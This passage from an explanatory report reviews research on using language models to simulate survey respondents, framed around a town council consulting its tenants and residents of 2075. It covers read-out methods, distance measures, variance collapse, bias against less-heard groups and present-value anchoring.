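The official could instead label the options A, B and C and read the probabilities the model gives to those letters. One run then gives roughly the same distribution as sampling endlessly at a temperature of one. But some companies reveal only the few most probable tokens, and a model that was about to begin with "My answer is" may give the letters little probability. The order and labelling of the options can also greatly affect the result. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) simulated 32 million answers with eight read-out methods and varied the format of the options. With the larger models, agreement between answers to the different formats was 0.27 using first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model had to choose a single option, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect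 agreement.

The third way is to ask the model what percentage of tenants would choose each option. The model then outputs the distribution as text, without playing any individual tenant.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to show how much the results of these methods can differ. They told each model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from those given in the prompt, but the results were much closer when the model stated the distribution or wrote out thirty flips in a row. The official who asked for a hundred residents of 2075 in a single request was using something like the thirty-flip method.

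The methods differ because they set the model different tasks. Sampling and token probabilities show how the model would reply as one speaker, and it can strongly favour one reply even when its training text contains much disagreement. Asking for percentages makes it describe the group from outside. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated percentages on questions from the World Values Survey. On average across three models, the answer with the highest token probability differed from the answer given the highest percentage on 37% of the questions. The token probabilities were far more concentrated than real opinion, while the stated percentages were slightly more spread out.

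Ahnert and colleagues found that having the model state percentages came closest to the answers of groups, while forcing it to choose a single answer did best at predicting individuals. But stated percentages give the council nobody to question, so the complaint about the school budget would never have appeared. Meister and colleagues mention a possible compromise in which the model states the percentages and an ordinary random-number generator draws individual answers from them.

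### How far apart are two sets of answers?

Suppose the council surveys its tenants about relocation and finds 50% in favour, 30% undecided and 20% against. A simulation of the same tenants gives 70%, 25% and 5%. There are two common ways to express the difference as one number.

The total variation distance adds up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halves the total:

½ × (|70 − 50| + |25 − 30| + |5 − 20|) = ½ × (20 + 5 + 15) = 20 percentage points

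This means at least 20 in every 100 simulated tenants would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match. The halving is needed because each change removes an answer from one option and adds it to another.

The 1-Wasserstein distance also counts how far those answers have to move. Of the 20 surplus tenants in favour, 5 must move one step to "undecided" and 15 must move two steps to "against". That makes 5 + 30 = 35 steps per 100 people, or an average of 0.35 steps per person. The running totals give the same result, because they differ by 20 points after the first option (70% versus 50%) and by 15 points after the second (95% versus 80%), for a total of 35.

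The two measures can rank simulations differently. A simulation with 70% in favour, 10% undecided and 20% against also has a total variation distance of 20 points, but its Wasserstein distance is only 0.20, because its errors are all between neighbouring answers. Wasserstein distance therefore suits answers with an order, such as degrees of agreement, while total variation is better for answers without one, such as which party someone votes for. Liu and colleagues rescale the Wasserstein distance by dividing it by the number of steps between the first and last options, which is two here, and subtracting the result from one, so the first simulation would score 0.825.

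The distance between a simulated distribution and the true one needs to be compared with the distance that random sampling alone would produce. Meister and colleagues calculated that thirty answers drawn at random from the true distribution would still miss it by an average of 11.5 points on their questions, so even a perfect simulator would look flawed with so few draws. The distance also depends on how the distribution is read from the model. If the token probabilities for the same tenants were 96%, 3% and 1%, the distance would be 46 points instead of 20, with no change to the model or the persona.

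A small distance can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that, of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-best fit for one model's stated percentages, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so a vague guess fitted them well. Both measures ignore who gave which answer, so a simulation could match the tenants' 50%, 30% and 20% exactly and still get every individual tenant's answer wrong.

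### What is left for a resident of 2075

The residents of 2075 have given no interviews or past answers, and there is no survey of them on which to fine-tune a model. Even the life-story method needs the town's demographic make-up in 2075, which is only a projection. A simulation of these residents therefore relies on an invented description and a model trained on earlier text. Models trained only on text from before a chosen past date can help researchers study this limitation, and real answers can correct a simulation of living people, but neither method provides answers from people in 2075.

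The software will still return an answer. The official can sample answers from a hundred simulated residents, read the token probabilities, or ask for percentages, and these three methods may give quite different levels of support for relocation. She could find out which estimate was closest for the tenants by asking some of them, but she can't ask the residents of 2075, so she would have to choose a method by how well it performed on people alive today.

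## How closely do simulated respondents match real ones?

For people alive today, how closely simulated respondents match real ones depends on what is being compared. A simulation can match the share of a group that chooses each answer to a question, or the answer a particular person gives. It can also match the combinations of views that individuals hold, so that the simulated group contains the same kinds of people as the real one.

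Suppose the council asks 100 tenants whether they would pay a higher local tax for flood defences (A) and whether they would accept losing the seafront road (B). Half say yes to each. If the same half say yes to both, 50 tenants support a plan that needs both measures. A simulation could also give 50 yes answers to each question but assign them independently, so only about 25 simulated tenants (0.5 × 0.5 × 100) would agree to both. The plan would then seem to have half its real support. If instead half the real tenants said yes only to A and the other half only to B, nobody would agree to both, but the simulation would still show about 25. Checking one question at a time would not reveal either error.

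### The shares for one question

Models do best at this level, provided researchers ask for the shares directly. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They measured the gap between simulated and real shares on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. On the American questions, the gap was 0.011 to 0.023 when the prompt gave a person's demographics and asked for the probability of each answer, and 0.056 to 0.090 when it asked for a single answer. The difference was larger on the world survey, where the gap was about 0.04 for probabilities and 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers. The smallest Llama model is an exception on the world survey, because most of the probabilities it returned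 were unusable.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found the same pattern with an older model, GPT-4o-mini. They used 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into twenty demographic groups. In 77% of the combinations of question and group, asking the model for percentages came closer to the real distribution than simulating individuals did. The survey came out before the model's knowledge cutoff, so its training data may have included summaries of the results.

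That possibility matters because no published tables will cover a council's question about its own sea wall. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) collects reports of failed simulations, including one by Morris and colleagues (2025). In that report, simulated answers came within about four points of real opinion on a question that pollsters often ask, but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration.

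Even when simulated respondents match real ones well, the personas may have little to do with it. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026), of the company Minds AI Labs, built panels of up to 500 personas, each with four demographic traits, and had several models answer "tick all that apply" questions from American and German surveys. Doudkin then asked the same models what percentage of the population would tick each option, without mentioning any persona. The panels missed the real percentages by 12.4 points on average, while the plain question missed by 6.3 and did better in all nine pairings of model and survey question. Personas that gave a probability for each option, instead of ticking boxes, missed by 5.3 points and beat the plain question in four of the nine pairings. For three demographic groups whose results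 had not been published, neither the panel nor the plain question did better than repeating the national percentages.

### One person's answer

If 60% of tenants favour relocation, someone who always guesses "relocation" will be right 60% of the time without knowing anything about them. The accuracy of predictions about individuals therefore needs to be compared with a baseline.

Chen and colleagues used half of the real survey data to build a lookup table of the most common answer for each combination of traits. They then tested the table and the models on people from the other half. On the American questions, the best model only tied with the table, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, beat both. On the world survey, every model scored well below the table. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the result.

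Perhaps a few demographic traits reveal too little about a person. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models much more information, using data from a telephone survey after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They put each respondent's answers to 28 questions into the prompt and had the models predict that person's answers to 14 others. They also told the models how the whole population had answered, so it is fair to compare them with a majority guess. The best model got 52.1% right, against 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, got 58.3% after training on about 960 of the survey's respondents.

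The models' accuracy depended heavily on the topic. On average, they correctly predicted 67% of answers about which party would best improve welfare, but only 23% of answers about whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China. The random forest reached 56% on the independence question. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge on such a sensitive subject, although the effects of removing that training varied widely between models.

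*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) used choices instead of survey answers. Chilean adults had each made twenty choices, each between two policy proposals, and three families of models simulated 1,991 of these people making the same choices. Each proposal's overall popularity predicted people's choices better than the models did.

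| Test | Best language model | Statistical predictor |
|---|---|---|
| American attitudes, Chen and colleagues | 58.9% | 62.2%, from demographics |
| Values in 63 countries, Chen and colleagues | 27.7% | 38.8%, from the most common answer among similar people |
| Taiwanese politics, Ku and colleagues | 52.1% | 58.3%, from demographics and 28 answers |
| Chilean policy choices, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia | 61.4% | 67.9%, from the popularity of each proposal |

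The statistical predictors had an advantage because they learned from real answers to the same questions by people from the same population. The council has no such answers from tenants it has not surveyed, so it could not build a lookup table for them. A language model that comes within six points of a trained predictor without any of its training data might therefore be useful.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how closely simulated respondents match real ones. The researchers used 28 short life stories about a person's work, family, friendships and death, and varied details such as income and age at death. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves, making nearly 30,000 choices. GPT-5.4 then chose between the same pairs. The researchers ran it before the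 human results were published, so it could not have copied them.

GPT-5.4's choice between two stories predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and about 68% when it reasoned first. The paper reports these results as correlations of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.36, which are roughly the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement (0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22).

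Part of the model's advantage is that people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same story 74% of the time. The researchers estimate that people answered as if at random 30% of the time, so a single respondent is a poor guide to anyone else. The estimate for GPT-5.4 is 6% to 9%. After allowing for the noise in people's answers, about 80% of people preferred the same story in an average pair. GPT-5.4 picked the majority's story in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first, though both estimates are quite uncertain.

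A perfect guess at the majority's preference would have given a correlation of 0.38 or 0.39, so GPT-5.4 came close to the best possible result for giving everyone the same answer. It did not learn much about individuals. Telling it a respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and even their answers to eight attitude questions, made no meaningful difference. This fits the less favourable studies, since Chen and colleagues compared their models with the majority's answer, which is much harder to beat than one other person. GPT-5.4 did provide a good estimate of the majority's preference without a survey.

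The study also tested how people trade one good against another. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the income it would give up for a longer life or an easier job was within 50% of the human figure. When it reasoned first, the difference was between 50% and 150%. However, the order of the stories affected its immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that models might reveal the preferences of people who left writing behind but cannot answer a survey, including past generations. They tested only living Americans, so this idea is untested for people like the family that donated the town's seafront.

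Longer records seem to help with simulating individuals. Park and colleagues prompted their agents with two-hour interviews of 1,052 Americans, and measured accuracy against how consistently people repeat their own answers. If a tenant gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, and her simulation matches her 68% of the time, its normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80 = 85%. Ku and colleagues cite 85% as the interview agents' result on the General Social Survey. This is impressive, but normalised accuracy is higher than raw accuracy, and it still needs to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

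Digital twins, which draw on a person's past answers, give a less encouraging result. Tigre and Souto report that Peng and colleagues (2025) studied twins of people who had each answered 500 or more questions, and found a correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and the people's own. The twins also tended to be stereotyped, too similar to one another and more rational than people are. The two results do not directly conflict, because correlation and normalised accuracy are different measures, but the second suggests that more data about someone does not guarantee a faithful copy.

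### The same answers from different people

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure for the problem of the 50 tenants and the 25. They had six models, most of them small, answer 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They simulated 100 people for each demographic group. The prompt for each question included a few of the simulated person's earlier answers, so that later answers could depend on them.

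For every real person, they then found the simulated person with the most similar full set of answers, and measured the distance between the two. The measure is

gap = D(real to simulated) ÷ D(real to real)

where D is the distance within which 95% of real people find their nearest match, among simulated people in the first case and other real people in the second. A gap of 1 means that the simulated crowd covers the real one as well as a fresh sample of real people would, and fresh samples did score almost exactly 1.

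| How the simulated people were made | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Answers drawn independently from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The independent draws, which are the simulated tenants from the example, covered the real population better than any of the six models. A Gaussian copula is a statistical model that also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated. Kumagae and Kaneko fitted both statistical methods to the same people they used for the test, which favours those methods. Even so, it is striking that models given a description of the person did worse than a method that ignores all connections between answers.

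The researchers then adjusted the models' answers until the shares for each question matched the real ones. The gaps shrank to between 1.13 and 1.15 on one survey and between 1.18 and 1.23 on the other, still well behind the copula. Giving the models their full history of answers and generating many more people also helped. But even with 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, none of the three models tested at that size reached 1. The study did not test life stories or fine-tuning, which might do better.

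Simulated answers can also be too strongly correlated. In the General Social Survey, a person's political outlook explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in Chen and colleagues' simulations it explained up to 67%. The models overstated how well most of the traits the researchers tested predict people's opinions.

This matters because officials and marketers often use surveys to find out which group feels most strongly about an issue. When Chen and colleagues used simulated answers this way, the differences between groups were two to four times too large. The simulation picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. It also produced false divisions between groups that barely differed, in up to 41% of the international cases. In the town, the council might prepare for a conflict between tenants and homeowners who mostly agree.

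### Too alike

Variance collapse appears at all three levels. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used the choices of the Chileans, 843 French adults and 434 Brazilian adults to place each person on a two-dimensional map, where people who chose similarly sit close together. The simulated people's positions varied 0.4% to 10.5% as much as the real people's, and they varied less in all 270 repetitions of the mapping.

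The models' choices also depended on details that should not matter. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the choices. The prompts gave each person's left-right position as a bare number, and in Chile one model, Qwen3-32B, tended to reverse the left-right split on the proposals. Labelling the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" moved the splits closer to the real ones in all three countries. However, agreement with individuals rose by only three or four points, and in Chile the simulated people became even more alike.

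Doudkin's panels showed the collapse clearly. In the American and German surveys where the simulated and real populations matched most closely, 66 of the 128 options available across the panels received no responses. With two of the five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had. No panel contained anyone who had married, had a child or been the victim of a crime. These experiences are uncommon, but a council may especially need to hear from people with uncommon experiences, such as a tenant whose home has just flooded.

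When Kumagae and Kaneko made the models' replies more random by raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5, the gap barely changed, and the simulated people became less like any real ones. Half of their models produced people clustered around typical profiles. The other half, on the election survey, produced people whose combinations of answers were unlike anyone's in the real sample.

Other prediction methods can also produce answers that vary too little. In Ku and colleagues' study, two language models kept about 85% of the real spread of answers on average, while the random forest kept 72%. On whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good, the random forest kept only 20%, less than any of the language models. Any method that gives each person their most likely answer will produce too many typical people. The study's prompts included 28 of each respondent's real answers, which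 probably helped keep the simulated people distinct.

### Too agreeable

Simulated people may also be nicer than real ones. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families hold conversations in simulated chatrooms. Compared with human chats, the conversations were more cheerful and repetitive, and early subjects tended to dominate. Models that reason before answering were somewhat less repetitive.

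The models also invented characters whose jobs did not match those of the world's workforce. Farm, fishery and elementary workers make up 40% of the workforce but at most 6.4% of the characters any model invented. Professionals make up 10% of the workforce but between 27% and 62% of the characters. Bian and colleagues trace this partly to books, where professionals account for about half of the job mentions they counted. They also examined two collections of rated replies of the kind developers use to train models, and found that cheerful and repetitive replies received higher ratings.

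All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The human chats came from two research collections, and neither they nor the simulated conversations were meetings about a real dispute. But the pattern fits Rountree and Gastil's simulated deliberation, which they admitted was tidier than a real one. An official who simulated a public meeting about the wall might see residents calmly discuss flood risk for an hour, and be unprepared for a real meeting where they argue about parking and a planning decision from ten years ago.

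### Would larger models fix it?

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, July 2026) reports the most systematic test of this so far. The researchers first took 85 small models of the same design, trained on the same kind of web text with different amounts of computing power. They tested these on the World Values Survey, on people's choices in psychology experiments, and on predicting Americans' answers in 2019 from their answers in surveys since 1986. Error fell steadily on all three tasks as computing power increased. They then used 35 existing models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to estimate how much the lower error would improve accuracy.

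Simulations of opinion surveys and most of the experiments should improve quickly with scale, but more slowly for populations that appear less often in English web text. Some of the projections are optimistic. For Myanmar, where the error was largest, the researchers estimate that it could approach zero with as little as 83 times the computing power. This assumes the error falls by the same amount each time computing power grows tenfold. If it instead falls by the same proportion, as in the general scaling law they start from, 83 times the computing power would cut it only to about a third of its current size.

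The researchers expect little improvement on at least a third of the experiments, including some on attitudes to risk. Further training on the experiments themselves did not help larger models do better on most of the hardest ones. Models also improve slowly at predicting a person's later answers. The best model got 65% right, and the researchers estimate that five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power.

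Ziems and colleagues got these results from base models, which they chose partly because the further training that turns a model into an assistant tends to collapse variance. Their study therefore cannot show that variance collapse will disappear from the chatbot an official would use.

Tests of finished assistants give weaker evidence that larger models match people better. Chen and colleagues found that their larger models exaggerated the link between identity and opinion at least as much as the smallest one, and often more. Kumagae and Kaneko found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually covered the real population better than their smaller versions, but both clustered more around typical people, and neither matched the copula. Abdel Haq and colleagues, however, found that larger OpenAI models matched people's life preferences better than the smallest ones did. Larger models may therefore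 get better at finding the majority view without getting much better at representing everyone else.

### Correcting a simulation with real answers

A council that has some real answers can use them to correct a simulation, but the right correction depends on the type of error. Tigre and Souto distinguish a panel with the wrong mix of people from one whose simulated members give inaccurate answers. If a simulated panel of tenants includes too many students, the council can give each student's answer less weight. If the model overstates how much students like relocation, reweighting will not help, and the council needs answers from real students. Correcting the overall result can also make the result for a particular group less accurate. In a study by Krsteski and colleagues (2025) that Tigre and Souto cite, a correction for the whole population increased the error for women by 58.5%.

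Tigre and Souto tested a method that combines a model's predictions with the answers of people who reply to a survey. It generally worked when the chance of replying depended on things the researchers knew about people, such as their age. They also simulated cases where the chance of replying depended on the answer itself, for example if tenants who opposed relocation were more likely to throw the survey away. In those cases, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time, instead of 95%.

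## Are the people who are heard least also simulated worst?

The council can use real answers to correct a simulation, but it has few from seasonal workers or people with no fixed address, the people it would most like to simulate. If simulations are also least accurate for them, the technique fails for the people it is most wanted for. Several studies have found lower accuracy for people who are heard less, but lack of a voice explains only part of it.

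### Two reasons to expect it

Language models learn from text, and some people leave very little of it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) cites an estimate that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, and notes that some cultures rely more on speech than on writing.

The other reason is that training text rarely shows who wrote it. A blind man posting about football seldom mentions that he is blind, whereas a newspaper article about blind people has the word "blind" in its headline. So an official who tells a model to answer as "a blind resident" may get something closer to the article than to the post.

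If scarce text is the problem, models should do worst with small, poor or badly connected groups. If the problem is text written by outsiders, models should do badly with any group that other people label more often than its own members do, which could include powerful groups.

### Fifty-nine countries

In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) had nine open models answer 160 questions from the World Values Survey as 2,420 kinds of people in 59 countries, such as Jordanian women aged 18 to 24. The researchers scored how closely each simulated distribution of answers matched the real one, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

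The models did best with Australia, North America and Europe, and worse with countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy rose with national income, internet use and the quality of government. Rich countries tend to have all three, so these correlations cannot show which one matters. The differences between countries were fairly small, with a standard deviation of 3% to 5.5% of a model's average score. Average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.74 across models, so choosing a poor model could easily reduce accuracy more than simulating a poorly covered country.

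On individual questions, however, the errors could be large. Over 95% of Iraqis in the survey trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. The model with the best average score, GLM-4-9B, put both at around 40%. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than like real Iraqis.

Scarce text may not be the only reason models simulate some groups badly. When survey respondents had to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security and 70% of Americans chose freedom. Prompted in English, Qwen2.5-72B had every simulated Jordanian choose freedom. Prompted in Arabic, it had 79% choose security, so it had evidently learned something about Jordanian opinion that the English prompt did not bring out. However, prompting in Arabic made the Llama 3 models less accurate for Arabic-speaking countries.

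Results from other countries broadly fit the link with wealth. *Beyond WEIRD* found that GPT-4's simulated participants from the United States and two rich, well-connected Gulf states, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, were on average reasonably similar to real ones. In Bangladesh, *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found that every model it tested did much worse than real people on culturally specific questions.

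### Inside Singapore

National averages can hide differences between groups in the same country. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the World Values Survey's 2,012 respondents in Singapore to find the most common answer to each of 214 questions in 98 groups. They then checked whether a model gave the same answer when told to play a typical member of each group.

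GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time for respondents grouped by combinations such as age and ethnicity. Seven small open models averaged 45% and did better with young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. The researchers then fine-tuned the small models on other groupings of the same respondents, such as sex and age.

| Group | Respondents | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
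| Malay, aged 35–44 | 41 | 38.1% | 56.9% |
| Malay Muslim | 227 | 44.0% | 62.5% |
| Chinese Buddhist | 517 | 44.4% | 62.1% |
| Chinese, aged 25–34 | 252 | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Chinese Protestant | 327 | 49.4% | 67.0% |

The models scored lowest on a small group within an ethnic minority, as the scarcity argument predicts. But they did hardly better with Chinese Buddhists, the largest group in the table, than with Malay Muslims. Tan and colleagues suggest that some groups may be easier to learn because their values match the leanings a model already has.

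The figure for Malays aged 35 to 44 is also uncertain because it comes from 41 respondents. Two or three people can change which answer is most common in a group that small, so some of the shortfall may come from the survey. The researchers found that the top answer's lead was no narrower in small groups, but a lead of the same size is less reliable with fewer people.

Fine-tuning helped every group in the table, but whether it made the results fairer depends on the measure. On a ten-point question, the average error for Malays aged 35 to 44 would fall from about 2.8 steps to 1.8, and for Chinese aged 25 to 34 from about 2.2 to 1.3. The gap between the two groups would shrink from 0.65 steps to 0.49, but the ratio of the Malay error to the Chinese error would rise from 1.30 to 1.37. Tan and colleagues use relative measures like this ratio and report that fine-tuning widened the disparity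 in the size of errors. Someone in the worse-served group might reasonably care more that the simulated answers had moved about one step closer to hers.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to simulate the same 2,012 people. The model estimated population averages moderately well, but it still understated how much Singaporeans disagree, and the relationships between its simulated opinions barely resembled the real ones.

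Some American results are similar. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports an error of about four points on approval of Donald Trump overall, about 15 points on average for Black and Hispanic respondents, and up to 30 points for small subgroups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) notes an earlier finding that people aged 65 or over are among those whose views models reflect least well when the models are given no persona.

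But models do not always disadvantage the same group. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes work by Boelaert and colleagues (2025) on "machine bias", in which models misrepresent groups but favour different ones depending on the model and the topic. A council could not assume that a model that represents tenants fairly on housing also does so on schools.

### Inaccuracy and caricature

A simulation can be wrong about a group without stereotyping it. Suppose 60% of tenants and 50% of homeowners favour relocation, a difference of 10 points. Dividing the simulated difference by the real one helps to identify the type of error:

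exaggeration = (simulated tenants − simulated homeowners) ÷ (real tenants − real homeowners)

| Simulated tenants | Simulated homeowners | Exaggeration | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 35% | 1 | Both figures are 15 points too low, but the difference is right |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | The difference has disappeared |
| 80% | 40% | 4 | The difference has become a caricature |

On family trust, the simulated Iraqis and Americans score about 0, while the exaggerated differences that Chen and colleagues found between groups correspond to scores of 2 to 4. The council should look for what is distinctive about tenants if the differences have disappeared, and doubt any dramatic division in the output if they are exaggerated.

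Chen and colleagues argued that models do the opposite of flattening minorities, because they also overstate how much of the variation in answers a trait explains. But that share can rise even when a model gets the difference between groups exactly right. Suppose two equally large political camps rate their confidence in banks at 4.75 and 5.25 out of 10 on average, and ratings within each camp have a standard deviation of 2. The camps explain 0.25² ÷ (0.25² + 2²), or about 1.5% of the variation. If a model gets both averages right but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.2, the share rises to 61%. Reduced variation within groups could therefore account for much of the apparent stereotyping, but not all of it, because the models also exaggerated the differences between the groups' average answers.

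### A group's own account and an outsider's

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models answering as members of a group sound more like actual members or like outsiders imitating them. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then had four models from 2023 answer in each identity and compared the results with both sets of human answers.

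One question was what it is like to have a given identity in America today. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to those of people with the identity in 18 comparisons for impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people.

The result for White people does not fit well with the idea that models simulate the least-heard groups worst. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their race because society treats it as the norm, so much of the text that does mention it comes from others. The problem seems to come from who uses the label. On political questions, the models were closer to outsiders than to group members in only 15 of 48 comparisons for White people, but in 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people. The effect was small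 when the models judged whether a message was offensive.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it answered that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border, which is how a sighted person might imagine blindness. The models also made groups too uniform. When simulating non-binary people, they repeatedly generated complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, while a real participant explained that he used both "he" and "they".

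Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the model's answers closer to what Black participants wrote, because names appear beside text more often than racial labels do. This method cannot help simulate people with impaired vision, because a name does not reveal that a person has it.

The council could run a small version of this test by asking thirty tenants for their views and asking thirty homeowners to answer as tenants. If the simulated answers were closer to the homeowners' guesses than to the tenants' views, the council could have learned as much by asking homeowners.

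### Disabled people, too cheerful or too sad

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people with 1,080 posts that three models wrote in the role of disabled people. More than 96% of each model's posts were positive, while 53% of the real ones were negative. A classifier found signs of depression in about 47% of the real posts and in none of GPT-4o-mini's, even when the persona had depression. "Journey" and "community" were typical words in the models' posts, while "job", "pain" and "doctor" were typical in the real ones.

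The comparison probably overstates the gap. The prompts asked the models to introduce themselves, which invites cheerfulness, whereas people often visit a forum because something has gone wrong. One of the six Reddit forums was for people with depression. Models also tend to be too cheerful in general. Even so, the missing topics matter, because a council that read only the simulated posts would learn about community spirit but little about hospital appointments, and relocation might well move the hospital.

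Other tests had the opposite result. Bombieri and colleagues cite a study in which models answered questionnaires as disabled people and reported less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. Disabled people often have lower incomes, so these answers are a caricature only if the simulated gap is larger than the real one.

### What narrows the gap

Real information about a group can help a great deal. When Jian and colleagues included a group's actual answers to three related survey questions in the prompt, most models became more accurate, and accuracy became more even across countries. With one way of choosing the questions, the standard deviation of GLM-4-9B's scores across countries fell from 4.9% to 2.6% of its average score. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) also found that personas drawn from behavioural data help when the data represent the population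 being simulated.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) notes, however, that richer profiles do not improve every aspect of a simulation equally, and *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) warns that adding demographic details can move error from one subgroup to another.

These remedies also require data that the most absent people are least likely to have supplied, and the same lack of data limits the tests. Jian and colleagues left out groups with ten or fewer respondents to a question, and Tan and colleagues required at least 30. The World Values Survey interviews adults, mostly in their homes, so it misses children and probably most people without a home. Wang and colleagues' youngest participants were 18. For refugees, a partnership involving UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, planned to launch a competition called SimulacraBench in August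 2026 to test whether synthetic data can complement direct contact with communities.

The claim that simulation error grows with absence has therefore been tested only on people who are present enough to survey. Extending it to the residents of 2075 is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because they have written nothing and every description of them comes from outsiders.

### Compared with silence

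Without even a poor simulation, a group often goes unmentioned. If no councillor has thought about seasonal workers, even a clumsy simulation of them might lead somebody to ask where they will live while the new town is being built. Wang and colleagues accept similar uses, such as pilot studies that supplement real participants or research that might distress them.

An outsider's caricature is less useful even for this purpose, because it tends to repeat what the people in the room already believe. For tasks such as brainstorming the possible harms of an app, Wang and colleagues found that prompts describing a personality type, a star sign or someone's pets and favourite meals produced at least as wide a range of answers as prompts naming a race, gender or disability. The official could therefore ask the model to answer as someone who works nights and rents a room above a shop, without mentioning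 nationality, and then take the resulting questions to the seasonal workers themselves.

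## Do simulated future people simply hold today's values?

The residents of 2075 cannot correct a simulation of themselves, so the council could misjudge their values and not find out for fifty years. One error that seems especially likely is present-value anchoring, the tendency of simulated people from another time to hold values close to those of the present. With this error, the town's hundred simulated residents of 2075 would live beside a higher sea but share the opinions of today's voters, so the council would in effect be consulting its current electorate again.

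### How far does the answer move?

Suppose that 40% of residents now think protecting wildlife should come before protecting property, that 55% will think so in 2075, and that a simulation of 2075 gives 43%. Real opinion moves 15 points and the simulation moves 3. Anchoring is the share of the real change that the simulation misses:

anchoring = 1 − (simulated − present) ÷ (later − present) = 1 − (43 − 40) ÷ (55 − 40) = 0.8

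A score of 0 means that the simulation moved exactly as far as real opinion did, and 1 means that it did not move at all. A negative score means that it moved too far, and a score above 1 means that it moved in the wrong direction. The formula also works for people of the past if their real answers replace the later ones.

Anchoring is easy to confuse with two other errors. A model may give every persona the values the model learned in training, whatever the date. It may also extend a current trend too far, which is overshooting. These invented figures show how each error would look if the official asked the same question about three dates.

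| | 1975 | Today | 2075 | Anchoring score for 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 25% | 40% | 55% | |
| Present-value anchoring | 37% | 40% | 43% | 0.8 |
| The model's own values | 70% | 70% | 70% | −1 |
| Overshooting | 10% | 40% | 70% | −1 |

It takes the other dates as well as the score to tell whether the model is expressing its own values or overshooting. The council could do part of this check now, because a survey of today's residents would show that 70% is wrong for them too.

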